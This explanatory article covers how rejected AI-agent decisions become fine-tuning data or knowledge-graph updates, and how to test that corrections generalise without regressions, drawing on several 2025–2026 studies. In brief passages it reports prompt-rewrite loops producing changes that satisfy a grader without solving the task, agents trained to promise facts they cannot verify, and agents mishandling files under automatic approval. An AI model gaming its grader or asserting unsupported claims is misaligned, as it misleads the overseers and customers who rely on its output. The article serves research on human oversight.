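# Correcting AI agents with fine-tuning or knowledge-graph updates, and checking that the corrections hold

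## How a rejected decision becomes a change to the agent

An AI agent is a language model that can answer in text and also take actions through software tools, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund, editing a file or sending a message. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as pursuing goals "with little to no human oversight", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the same phrase in its definition. A business can give an agent less freedom by keeping a human in the loop, which means that a person reviews a proposed action and approves or refuses it before anything happens.

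A rejection is a person's refusal of an action the agent proposed, with or without a reason. On its own, it stops that action but doesn't change the agent, which may well propose the same thing again. A correction is the lesson someone draws from the rejection and the change they make to the system because of it. The two main ways to make that change are fine-tuning, which trains the model further and changes the numbers inside it, and updating the facts and rules the model looks up, which doesn't change the model itself. These facts and rules may be stored in a knowledge graph. Either method can fix the rejected case but still miss similar cases or break ones that used to work.

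In an invented example, a shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. A customer wants to return a headset he bought 40 days ago. It works, but he has changed his mind. The agent proposes a full refund. The reviewer rejects it because the shop only accepts returns after 30 days if the goods are faulty. She clicks "reject" and opens the next case without recording her reason.

### The stages of the loop

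The loop begins when the agent receives a description of the case (the customer's message, the order record, and anything it has looked up) and proposes an action with its details, here a refund of a certain amount on a certain order. The agent is an AI system in the sense Bengio and colleagues use, which combines one or more models with other components. A correction can go into the model or into something around it.

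*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a working loop of this kind at the company T-Tech. The team first logs how human operators handle support sessions, typically for a week or at least one business cycle, and trains a model to predict the operator's next action. The model then works as a copilot, proposing actions that the operator accepts or corrects by hand. Steps that do not affect the customer can run without approval, but a person must approve sending a message or ending the interaction. When an operator rejects a proposal, the team obtains the right action for that step and keeps it for later versions of the model. The useful record therefore contains the situation, the model's proposal, and the correct action.

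Some designs collect much more from a reviewer than the single click in the shop example. In the customer-support loop of *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025), the system retrieves relevant knowledge and drafts two replies. A human support worker marks the better reply, records whether she used it, critiques it, judges whether the retrieved knowledge was relevant, and adds any knowledge that was missing. A human expert and a second language model then check her notes for conflicts, and the notes are used in further training.

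The record of a rejected decision describes one case, so the next step is to draw a lesson from it that also covers new cases. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this step explicit for agents that write software. Its system checks the user's message for a reusable correction, using the recent conversation to work out what the user meant. It then determines whether the requirement should outlast the current task and where it applies, for instance in one project or everywhere. From each reusable correction it extracts the desired behaviour, the scope, the conditions and the exceptions, and compares the result with the rules already in its library, which it may revise or replace. Feedback whose meaning or scope remains unclear does not become an active rule. In the refund example, the behaviour would be "refuse", the condition "more than 30 days since purchase" and the exception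 "faulty goods".

Fine-tuning doesn't require a written lesson. Engineers can put the record straight into the training data, and the agent learns whatever general pattern the training produces. That pattern can fit every training example and still be wrong in other cases. When the pattern amounts to a goal, Bengio and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation.

Once the lesson is in place, someone has to check how the agent handles later cases. Before release, the team can test the agent on held-out cases, which it keeps out of the correction process and uses only for testing. It can also run a replay, in which the changed agent handles a logged past case again. After release, the simplest measure is the recurrence rate, the share of later in-scope cases in which the corrected error appears again. If 40 more customers ask the shop to take back working goods after the return window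 has closed, and the agent proposes a refund to 6 of them, the recurrence rate is 6/40, or 15 per cent.

At T-Tech, Borovkov and colleagues monitor the live system. When its metrics cross a guardrail for a slice of traffic, automation stops for that slice and the model returns to copilot mode. Operators accept or correct its proposals, and the team retrains it on recent data.

### One rejection, several lessons

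The agent could learn at least three lessons from the reviewer's click: "no refunds after 30 days unless faulty", "no refunds on headsets", and "refuse refunds". All three give the right decision on the case she rejected, but only the first is the shop's policy. The other two give decisions that differ from the policy on some cases she has not seen. Suppose that before the correction the agent would have granted a refund in every row below, and that the shop takes back working goods for any reason within 30 days.

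| Case | Right decision | "No refunds after 30 days unless faulty" | "No refunds on headsets" | "Refuse refunds" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working headset, 40 days (the rejected case) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Working kettle, 45 days | Refuse | Refuse | Refund | Refuse |
| Faulty headset, 40 days | Refund | Refund | Refuse | Refuse |
| Working headset, 10 days | Refund | Refund | Refuse | Refuse |
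| Working kettle, 10 days | Refund | Refund | Refund | Refuse |

The scope of a correction is the set of cases it should apply to. Here the scope is working goods of any kind after 30 days, so it includes the late kettle even though the corrected case involved a headset. A near miss is a case that resembles the corrected one but lies outside the scope, and the agent should handle it as before. The faulty headset at 40 days is a near miss because it differs from the corrected case only in being faulty. A regression is a case that the agent handled correctly before the update and incorrectly after it. If the shop's agent learns "no refunds on headsets", the faulty headset and the ten-day-old headset both become regressions.

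These ideas come largely from research on editing what language models state as fact. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. If someone corrects a model's answer to a question about who the British prime minister is, its answers to rephrasings of the question should change too, and so should its answer when asked which country that person leads. The paper calls inputs "hard in-scope" if it takes some reasoning to connect them with the edit, and "hard out-of-scope" if they resemble the edit but should not be affected by it. For example, a correction about how to classify the ship USS Lawrence should not change the answer about USS Sumner, although the two questions are worded almost identically.

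Mitchell and colleagues also concede that the correct scope may be "unknown or ambiguous". Their method stores corrections in a list outside the model and trains a small classifier, on examples labelled in-scope or out-of-scope, to estimate the probability that a new input falls under each correction. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second small model answers using that correction; otherwise the original model answers as before. Engineers can therefore inspect and test how scope is decided. Ordinary fine-tuning also leads the model to treat some cases as covered and others not, but nobody decides explicitly which ones.

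### Three requirements

A correction has to fix the rejected case, carry over to the rest of its scope, and leave other cases alone. *Knowledge Localization* (2024), which draws on earlier work by Yao and colleagues, has the names reliability, generalization and locality for these properties. To write them down, let $f$ be the agent before the update and $f^*$ the agent after it. Let $x_e$ be the rejected case, $y_e$ the right decision on it, $S$ the scope, and $y(x)$ the right decision on any case $x$. Then the requirements are:

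$$f^*(x_e) = y_e$$

$$f^*(x) = y(x) \quad \text{for every other } x \in S$$

$$f^*(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x \notin S$$

Real updates rarely meet conditions like these on every case, so researchers measure how often they hold. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, defines locality as an average over the cases outside the scope:

$$\text{Loc} = \mathbb{E}_{x \notin S}\,\mathbb{1}\{f^*(x) = f(x)\}$$

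$\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the old and new agents agree and 0 when they differ, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. Three of the five refund cases lie outside the scope. The lesson about 30 days preserves all three decisions and scores 3/3. "No refunds on headsets" preserves only the decision on the ten-day-old kettle and scores 1/3, and "refuse refunds" scores 0/3. These cases were hand-picked, so the fractions only illustrate the arithmetic. Nobody can list every case outside the scope of a real correction, and the survey reports that existing methods generally choose a particular range of them in advance. A locality score therefore depends on which cases the tester chose.

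Each requirement is of little use without the others. An agent that refuses every refund passes on the rejected case and on everything else in scope, and fails only on customers who were entitled to a refund. An unchanged agent has perfect locality but still makes the original mistake. A team that tests only the rejected case will pass all three lessons in the table, including the one that makes the agent refuse every refund.

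Locality differs slightly from regressions because it compares the new agent with the old one whether or not the old one was right. If the agent used to refuse faulty toasters by mistake and the update happens to correct this, locality falls but there is no regression. A shop will usually care more about regressions, but to count them it needs to know the right decision in each case. Measuring locality only requires running both versions of the agent.

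An update that causes regressions may still contain a good repair. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated loop that rewrites an agent's prompt, the written instructions it receives with each task. If the pass rate on the training cases drops after a change, the loop identifies the newly failed cases, diagnoses what the change broke and requests a revision that keeps the original repair without the damage. The component that grades the revision receives both the old and new failures, because it might otherwise reject a correct repair. After three failed attempts, the loop restores the last prompt known to work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* acknowledges that repeated retries can produce changes that satisfy the grader without solving the task.

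### Where the correction lives

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. During training, software repeatedly gives the model an example, compares its output with the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the desired output more likely. Fine-tuning continues this process after the initial training, with examples or rewards chosen for a particular purpose. For the shop, an example might pair the description of the headset case with the decision to refuse.

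Usually no single weight stores the number 30 or the word "faulty". A training step changes many weights at once, and those same weights also affect decisions about kettles. Corrections keep arriving, so a team may fine-tune each version from the last, which Bengio and colleagues list as continual fine-tuning. To protect old behaviour, the team can use rehearsal, which mixes earlier training examples with the new corrections. In weight editing, a narrower technique, engineers compute a small change to selected weights that should alter one fact.

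A knowledge graph is stored outside the model. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) say that the definition remains contentious and adopt a broad one: a graph of data about the real world, whose nodes represent entities and whose edges represent relations between them. An edge and the two nodes it connects form a triple, which states one fact as subject, relation and object. The shop's graph might contain the triples (order 7731, contains, headset) and (standard returns, window in days, 30).

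Some knowledge does not fit into a single triple. Hogan and colleagues contrast "Santiago is the capital of Chile", which a triple can hold, with "all capitals are cities", which needs a rule or an ontology (a formal description of kinds of things and how they relate). The shop's policy also needs a rule or an ontology, because it covers all orders and has an exception. The mistaken lesson about headsets fits into the triple (headset, refundable, no), so someone correcting the graph in a hurry may find it easier to write down than the actual policy.

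The agent uses the graph through retrieval. When a request arrives, the system searches the graph for relevant entries and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model then produces a decision. The model's weights don't change, so a corrected triple can affect a decision only if the search finds it and the model uses it properly.

| Kind of update | Where the correction lives | Who can read it | How to undo it |
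|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Across many of the model's weights | Nobody directly; people infer it from the agent's behaviour | Reload the weights saved before the training, which also discards the other lessons from that run |
| Weight editing | In a small change to selected weights | Nobody directly, though engineers can see which weights changed | Subtract the stored change or reload the earlier weights |
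| Knowledge-graph update | In triples and rules outside the model | Anyone with access to the graph | Delete the new triple or rule, or restore the old one |

A person can read and remove plain-text corrections, such as the rules that Zhou and colleagues keep outside the weights, just as they can entries in the graph. Which part to change depends on why the agent went wrong, and a single click on "reject" doesn't show that. The choice also affects upkeep. If the shop extends its window to 45 days next spring, an employee can find the triple that holds the number 30 and replace it. If the shop has trained the limit into the weights, it has no such entry to replace and will have to train and check the agent again.

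## What a rejection does and does not tell the system

When the shop's reviewer clicked "reject" on the headset refund, the log recorded only that a person had refused this action in this situation. The entry doesn't show why the refund was wrong or what the agent should have done instead. A reviewer can tell engineers more by giving a reason, choosing a different action or editing the proposed one, but any of these can still mislead them.

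### From a bare "no" to an edit

Suppose the agent has three options for the headset (refund, refuse, or offer store credit) and gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, trains models that learn only whether the option they chose was right. The training loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is

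$$L = (r - p_a)^2$$

Here $p_a$ is the probability the model gave to the action it took, and $r$ is 1 if that action was right and 0 if it was wrong. For the rejected refund the loss is $(0 - 0.7)^2 = 0.49$, and training reduces it by making a refund less likely. The formula has no term for the other two options, so the loss falls by the same amount whether the model switches to refusing or to store credit. A rejection alone identifies the right action only when there are two options.

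Bare rejections are still worth keeping. Yuan says it is common to fine-tune only on the actions that turned out right. On questions from bank customers, a model trained on 5,000 logged outcomes, both successes and failures, was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than one trained on the successes alone. When it gave an answer a probability of at least 0.95, it was right 98.6 per cent of the time, against 94.2 per cent for the model trained only on successes, though it was that confident less often. Yuan generated the outcomes from known answers, so the comparison leaves out the errors that human reviewers make.

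A reason gives the system more information than a rejection alone. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took good answers to 500 hard questions, many about software or mathematics, and had a model plant errors in them, such as a reversed condition or a missing safety detail. They then asked the same model and a smaller one to improve the flawed answers, with varying amounts of help. The table shows the share of answers in which the model repaired the planted error.

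| Feedback given | Larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) | Smaller model (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The larger model found most of the errors without help, so feedback mattered mainly for the rest. Those were also the errors that an automated judge, a stronger language model, judged least reliably. It compared the larger model's attempts with and without feedback, and when only the one with feedback had fixed the error, it preferred that one just 54.6 per cent of the time. For the smaller model, whose errors were easier to spot, the figure was about 81 per cent. A team that uses a language model to screen its reviewers' rejections could therefore throw out the most useful ones, because a model that couldn't find a mistake may not recognise the repair either.

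Feedback also helped in real conversations, raising the repair rate from 70 to 89 per cent for the larger model and from 26 to 53 per cent for the smaller. That evidence is weaker, since the automatic grader agreed poorly with a human annotator there (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The models also revised a single answer with the feedback in front of them and were not retrained, so the gains don't measure how a correction carries over to later cases. Often it shouldn't carry over, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan, which is a personal preference. A filtering model classified only 47.9 per cent of the complaints as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

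A replacement action shows what the expert would have done instead, which a bare "no" does not. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats the two actions as a preference pair, meaning that the expert prefers her action to the system's in this situation. Her choice may be something the system would never have proposed. An edit also shows that the proposal was nearly right and in which direction it was off. If the agent proposes refunding £80 and the reviewer changes this to £75 to keep back the delivery charge, engineers can see that the decision to refund was right but the amount was too high. But people also edit proposals that were already fine, as T-Tech found when it examined its operators' rejections.

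### What T-Tech's operators rejected

The customer-support system that Borovkov and colleagues built at T-Tech has three stages: logging, copilot and selective automation. In the third stage, the model carries out some actions alone. To decide which ones, the team trains a second model, the critic, on the copilot's accept and reject records. The critic estimates the probability $c(s,a)$ that action $a$ is right in situation $s$. The system executes the action if $c(s,a)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$ and otherwise hands control to an operator. The team sets $\tau$ so that operators would accept a target share of the actions that pass, for example 90 per cent.

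Those records cover only actions that affect the customer, because only these need approval. After a rejection, the operator works by hand until the next such action, when control returns to the model. In one week, operators accepted 91.7 per cent of proposed chat transfers but only 50.8 per cent of proposed messages, where tone and wording matter more.

Borovkov and colleagues compared the automated system with purely human work in a seven-day randomised test of about 15,500 customers per group. Operators spent an average of 139 seconds per customer with the system and 227 without it, a reduction of 39 per cent. Compared with T-Tech's existing chatbot, the system reduced operator time by 16 per cent. It completed 45 per cent of sessions without an operator, including those in which the customer stopped replying. Blind ratings showed no significant difference in how correctly the two groups'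 problems were resolved. Because the test evaluated the system as a whole, it doesn't show how much the rejections contributed.

The team then asked why operators had rejected 9,370 proposals over four days. Simple rules sorted the rejections into seven groups according to what the model had proposed and what the operator did instead. Annotators read 100 random examples from each group with their full context, wrote down why the operator had probably refused, and assigned a category. To estimate the share of all rejections with a given cause, the team scaled up the samples:

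$$\hat{p} = \sum_{g=1}^{7} \frac{N_g}{9370}\,\hat{p}_g$$

$N_g$ is the number of rejections in group $g$, and $\hat{p}_g$ is the share of that group's sample with the cause in question. With samples of this size, chance alone would move an overall percentage by at most about 4 points either way. The annotators may also have misjudged what had been acceptable, which is a larger source of uncertainty.

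They attributed 43.2 per cent of the rejections to errors by the model, which opened the wrong procedure, closed a chat too early, or answered only one of a customer's several questions. In another 37.2 per cent, the proposal was acceptable, but the operator softened a message, ran an optional check, or followed a different permitted procedure. A further 6.9 per cent came from limits of the environment, such as a photograph that a text-only model couldn't see or an outage that operators knew about from elsewhere. The remaining 12.7 per cent fitted no stable category.

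Even errors attributed to the model may have another cause. Borovkov and colleagues estimate that up to about 26 per cent of all rejections may stem from how the software assembled and trimmed the model's input, for instance by dropping a crucial message. Training the model can't restore that message. Operators' corrections can still be useful for training, and adding them to the historical logs raised accuracy on the kinds of cases operators had rejected. But a team that treats every rejection as an error will also train the model on many of the operators' personal preferences.

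### Five kinds of override

Singh and colleagues cite a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of medication alerts, depending on the study. They propose learning from these overrides and sorting them into five kinds, because each kind requires a different change. The last column of the table below gives an invented example of each from the shop.

| Kind | Why the clinician overrides | What to change | At the shop |
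|---|---|---|---|
| Context | She knows something the system doesn't | The information the system receives | The customer admitted by phone that he had dropped the headset |
| Judgement | She has the same information and disagrees | The model of which actions are good | She thinks the evidence of a fault is too thin |
| Workflow | She agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools | Nothing; leave the case out of training | The payment system is down until tomorrow |
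| Protocol | A local rule takes precedence | The record of rules that apply | Refunds above £200 need a manager |
| Capability | She lacks the skill or confidence to carry it out | The estimate of her skill, and the help she gets | A new employee has never handled a refund abroad |

Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so the system would have to infer the kind of override from what they did instead, their past overrides, what skilled colleagues did with the same advice, and any reason they gave.

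The last kind leads to what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias, in which a system stops giving correct but difficult advice because most of the people judging it couldn't carry it out. Suppose the system correctly advises starting a certain heart-failure drug. Of 50 clinicians, 35 have little experience with the drug and refer the patient to a cardiologist, while 15 experienced ones follow the advice. A model that weights every response equally learns that referral is better and stops recommending the drug.

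Their remedy is to give skilled clinicians more weight. The probability that a clinician prefers her own action $a'$ to the recommendation $r$ is

$$P(a' \succ r) = \sigma\big(\beta(\kappa)\,[R(a') - R(r)]\big), \qquad \beta(\kappa) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\kappa$$

$R$ is the value of an action for this patient in this organisation, $\kappa$ is the clinician's skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A high $\beta$ makes the choice stronger evidence about $R$. The training loss multiplies each clinician's contribution by $\beta$ again, so the ranking depends on the sum of $\beta^2$ over the clinicians on each side.

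Whether this keeps the model recommending the drug depends on two constants, $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$, that nobody has measured. If the cautious majority of 35 have a skill of 0.2, the 15 experts have a skill of 1, and both constants are 1, the majority contributes $35 \times 1.2^2 \approx 50$ and the experts contribute $15 \times 2^2 = 60$, so the model keeps recommending the drug. If $\beta_1$ is only 0.5, with everything else the same, the sums are about 42 and 34, and the model still learns to refer.

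The system also cannot measure skill directly. It estimates $\kappa$ from how well the current model predicts a clinician's choices, so an expert who rightly disagrees with a mistaken model looks unskilled. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose checking the estimates against patients' outcomes, which requires knowing whether the decision caused the outcome. The proposal grew out of work on one live platform and has no results yet. The clinician numbers are illustrative, and the team describes validation as under way. The five kinds are a useful checklist, but there is no evidence yet that software can tell them apart or that the weighting improves advice.

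### Decisions that leave no useful label

Rejections come only from decisions that someone reviewed. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases him. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) expresses the effect on training data as

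$$p_{\text{train}}(i) \propto p_{\text{cand}}(i)\,e(i)$$

The share of case $i$ in the training data depends on how often the case arises, $p_{\text{cand}}(i)$, and on the chance $e(i)$ that the system acts on it and so observes the outcome. For the shop, $e(i)$ is the chance that a person reviews the decision. If that chance is zero, the logs will contain no corrections for that case.

Selective automation creates this gap by design, because the system executes its most confident actions without asking. For example, the shop's agent might make 1,000 decisions, carry out the 600 it is surest of, and pass the other 400 to the reviewer. If 3 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second are wrong, she has a chance to catch 80 errors but never sees the other 18. Checking a random 5 per cent of the 600 would add 30 cases and find about one error, suggesting roughly 20 in the whole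 group. The estimate is crude, but the sampling gives every automated decision some chance of review. T-Tech has a partial check during calibration, the first part of its third stage, when an operator reviews the final action of each session.

Review doesn't guarantee a correct label. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, researchers planted errors among the ratings and asked experts to verify them. The experts flagged 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct ratings. Suppose the shop's reviewer did equally well on 1,000 proposals, of which 100 were wrong. She would reject 44 of the wrong proposals and 90 of the 900 right ones. Only about a third of her 134 rejections would be correct, and she would approve the other 56 wrong proposals. Refunds may be easier to judge than teaching, but if a reviewer's accuracy stays the same while the agent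 improves, a larger share of her rejections will be mistaken.

Approvals may also become less informative over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows people who review code changes written by AI agents. Their approval rate for these changes rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths of their reviews, while their approval rate for human-written changes fell. The size of the agents' changes stayed flat, which is the study's evidence that the work did not get easier. But size is an imperfect measure of difficulty, and some of the extra trust may have been deserved.

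Other approvals involve hardly any review. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files involved users who had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that didn't make clear what the action would do. Clearer displays may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

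The last gap is in actions the agent never proposes. If offering an exchange would suit customers better than refusing, but the agent only ever suggests refunds or refusals, the reviewer may approve hundreds of refusals without anyone finding out. Yuan's logs avoid this problem because actions were chosen at random from all the options a tenth of the time. A shop could safely choose actions this way only where a person reviews the result.

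The problem can also reinforce itself. Singh and colleagues point out that once overrides have taught a system to stop making a recommendation, nobody can override it, so no new evidence shows whether dropping it was a mistake. Override rates then look reassuringly low. Singh and colleagues suggest periodically testing dropped recommendations on held-out cases.

### When the right answer is a bad example

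A replacement action can be correct and still be poor training data. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) examines replies that T-Tech's operators wrote to customers about its referral programme. An operator may tell a customer that a bonus will arrive on Friday because she can see the date in a restricted record. An agent trained to imitate her reply learns to promise a date it cannot check.

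The team built a verification agent that split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims and checked each against the documents and customer records available to the support agent. It found full support for 74.8 per cent of the claims, and only 54.8 per cent of the replies had no unresolved claims. The team tuned the checker to miss few unsupported claims, which meant accepting more false alarms. In a test on 100 examples, it found 90 per cent of the unsupported claims, but only 66 per cent of those it flagged were really unsupported. If those rates held for all the replies, the true share of unsupported claims would be nearer 18 per cent than 25. Operators' own mistakes affected at most about 5 per cent of the examples that people inspected, so most of the unsupported claims resulted from limits on what the support agent could see.

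Stoianov and colleagues used the verified claims as training targets and sent the unverified ones to people who could fill the gaps. Training also rewarded the agent for stating only what its own retrieved evidence supported. In a randomised test, the finished system closed 80.8 per cent of conversations without an operator, compared with 63.3 per cent for the existing bot. The agent, tools and documents were all new, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of checking claims.

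### Choosing which part to change

About 1,130 of the roughly 2,190 unsupported claims concerned customer data that was missing or incomplete in the agent's tools. Another 580 concerned general facts missing from the documents, and 480 concerned rules of service, such as whether the company can reconsider a decision. Stoianov and colleagues send the first kind to software developers, the second to an editor, and the third to whoever maintains the agent's instructions. In that service, about half of the gaps would have remained if the company had only edited documents or retrained the model.

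The same sorting applies to the rejected headset refund. Someone should first compare the rejection with the shop's policy, then read the log to see what information the agent had when it proposed the refund.

| What the check shows | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The headset was faulty, so the policy allows the refund | Reviewer's mistake | Reverse the rejection and keep it out of training |
| The order tool gave the purchase as 10 days old | Broken tool | Fix the tool |
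| The graph gives the return window as 45 days, or has no rule for late returns | Wrong or missing fact | Correct the graph |
| The graph holds the right rule, but the rule never reached the prompt | Failed search | Fix the search |
| The prompt held the right date and rule, and the agent still proposed a refund | Wrong habit | Fine-tune |

The wrong repair can make the agent worse. Suppose the order tool reported that a headset was 10 days old instead of 40, and an engineer fine-tunes the agent to refuse the refund. The input in that training example shows a ten-day-old headset, so the example teaches the agent to refuse returns that the shop accepts.

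Replaying a case helps to show whether the agent lacked a fact or has a wrong habit. The team puts the correct date and rule into the prompt by hand and runs the case several times. If the agent now refuses the refund, it lacked information. If it keeps proposing one, correcting the graph won't be enough. In a test of this kind on 207 conversations that depended on the knowledge base, Stoianov and colleagues replaced the agent's search results with the correct material. The share of answers flagged as unsupported or against the rules fell only from 8.3 to 8.2 per cent, so better search would have fixed almost none of those errors.

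Reviewers can do some of this sorting when they reject. Borovkov and colleagues suggest replacing the single button with choices such as "acceptable with minor edits", "incorrect" and "missing verification". The support workers in *Agent-in-the-Loop* already report missing knowledge as they review. Either approach takes the reviewer a little time on every case, but then someone else doesn't have to reconstruct the problem from the logs.

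The software company Databricks offers a product that routes written feedback automatically. InfoQ (2025) covered the method as a feature of the company's agent-building platform, but the fullest description is Databricks' own *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)*. In its example, an assistant recommends a date function that works in several database systems but not in PostgreSQL, which the customer uses. An expert writes that answers should be compatible with PostgreSQL. The assistant stores the comment in memory and retrieves it for later questions that seem relevant, a step Databricks calls scoping. It must also decide which components should respond to the comment, a step Databricks calls assignment. When someone later asks how to subtract two dates, the comment changes both the search query and the final answer. It should not affect a question about charting software.

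Databricks reports that 32 comments raised adherence to the experts' expectations from 11.7 to nearly 80 per cent on questions the assistant had not seen. The company ran the test on its own dataset, wrote the comments from the same list of expectations it used for scoring, and used language models as judges. The result is evidence that the comments carried over to new questions, but it doesn't show how often they also changed answers that should have stayed the same, because Databricks gives no score for near misses like the charting question.

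Assignment here is also narrower than the diagnosis in the table, because it only chooses between the parts of the assistant that search and the parts that write. If the shop's reviewer wrote "no refunds on working goods after 30 days", such a system could store the comment and apply it to the late kettle. It would store the comment even if she had misremembered the policy. If the order tool had supplied the wrong date, the comment would not fix the fault. Databricks describes no step for tracing an error back to a tool or to the person who gave the feedback.

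## Fine-tuning on corrections

Engineers use fine-tuning when an agent has a wrong habit and isn't just missing a fact. They can train it on the action the reviewer chose instead, on the pair of rejected and chosen actions, or on a score for how people reacted. Each method needs different records, and none fully determines how the agent will behave later.

### Training on the replacement action

Supervised fine-tuning needs the situation $s$ and the replacement action $a^+$. It makes the replacement more likely by reducing the loss

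$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to action $a$ in situation $s$. In the headset example, the agent assigned refusing a probability of 0.2, so the loss is $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11. A language model writes an action as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the loss for the action is the sum of the losses for its tokens. So when the replacement is a written reply, the model learns the reviewer's wording along with her decision.

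The rejected refund doesn't appear in the formula. Its probability falls only because the probabilities must add up to 1, and it may not fall far enough. If the probability of refusing rises from 0.2 to 0.45 and the probability of refunding drops from 0.7 to 0.5, the agent is still more likely to give the refund. The example also doesn't show which detail mattered, the 40 days or the headset.

T-Tech built its customer-support agent by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on operators' logged actions. Borovkov and colleagues compared an early version with five models that received the same session but had not been fine-tuned on the logs. The fine-tuned model matched the operator's action in 65.5 per cent of cases, while Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the others, matched it in 32.9 per cent. The team had not included the company's full procedures in the prompt, so a more complete prompt might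 narrow the gap.

### T-Tech's mixing experiment

The team then tested whether fine-tuning on operators' corrections worked better than fine-tuning on ordinary logs. It collected a week of rejected proposals, took the operator's action as the right answer for each, and mixed these corrections with log examples in different proportions. It tested each model on ordinary logs and on about 2,500 held-out rejections.

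| Log examples | Corrections | Accuracy on ordinary logs | Accuracy on held-out rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170,000 | 0 | 71.25% | 14.88% |
| 170,000 | 40,000 | 71.07% | 25.72% |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 69.52% | 25.74% |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 69.77% | 21.76% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 59.10% | 17.60% |
| 50,000 | 20,000 | 67.25% | 22.92% |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 59.11% | 19.96% |

Adding 40,000 corrections to the 170,000 log examples raised the number of held-out rejections the model handled correctly from about 370 to about 640, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary cases. This is good evidence that corrections carry over to cases outside the training set, but the result is modest because the model still disagreed with the operator on nearly three quarters of the held-out rejections.

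It is hard to know how much of that disagreement is error. The test counts an answer as right if it matches what the operator did, with some leeway for wording. But operators also reject acceptable proposals, in more than a third of cases by the team's own count. In those cases, a model gets credit if it has learned the operators' taste but not if it repeats the acceptable proposal. Some of the 10.8-point gain may therefore come from learning taste rather than correcting errors.

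The figure for ordinary logs has a different weakness, which is that it shows only the net change in errors. A fall of 0.18 percentage points means 18 more errors in every 10,000 cases. That could be 18 regressions and no repairs, or 500 regressions and 482 repairs. To find out which, a team has to compare the two models case by case.

The other mixes don't show a clear pattern. With 100,000 log examples, accuracy on rejections rises steadily as corrections increase from 10,000 to 40,000, as expected. But the mix with the fewest corrections scores about 10 points below the other two on ordinary logs, and their extra corrections can hardly explain the gap. A shortage of data doesn't explain it either, since 64,000 log examples and no corrections gave 71.19 per cent on a similar measure in a separate experiment. A bad training run or an unlucky sample seems more likely. Borovkov and colleagues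 report one figure per mix and no repeat runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

The mix of 40,000 corrections and 40,000 other examples did worse on both tests than the mix of 20,000 corrections and 50,000 other examples. Rejected cases are unusual, so a training set that is half rejections misrepresents the daily work. Accuracy also fell when the team evened out how often each tool appeared in the training data. It fell at every size the team tried, by 5 points with 4,000 examples and by 2 points with 64,000. How often operators use each tool is useful information, and a set of corrections doesn't preserve it.

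### Training on the rejected and replacement pair

Preference training also uses the rejected action, $a^-$. The best-known version is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid s)}\right]\right)$$

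$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is a constant that the engineers choose. Each fraction measures how much an action's probability has changed since this training began. The loss falls when the replacement's fraction grows relative to the rejected action's.

It can gain while losing probability itself. Suppose training changes the agent's three options as follows.

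| Action | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refund (rejected) | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Refuse (the reviewer's choice) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Offer store credit | 0.10 | 0.85 |

The probability of refusing has halved, but the probability of refunding has fallen to a fourteenth of its earlier value, so the difference inside the brackets rises from 0 to $\ln 7$. With $\beta = 1$, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13. By this measure the training has gone well, but the agent now offers store credit, which nobody asked for. The formula contains only the two actions in the pair, so it doesn't determine which other actions gain the probability those two lose.

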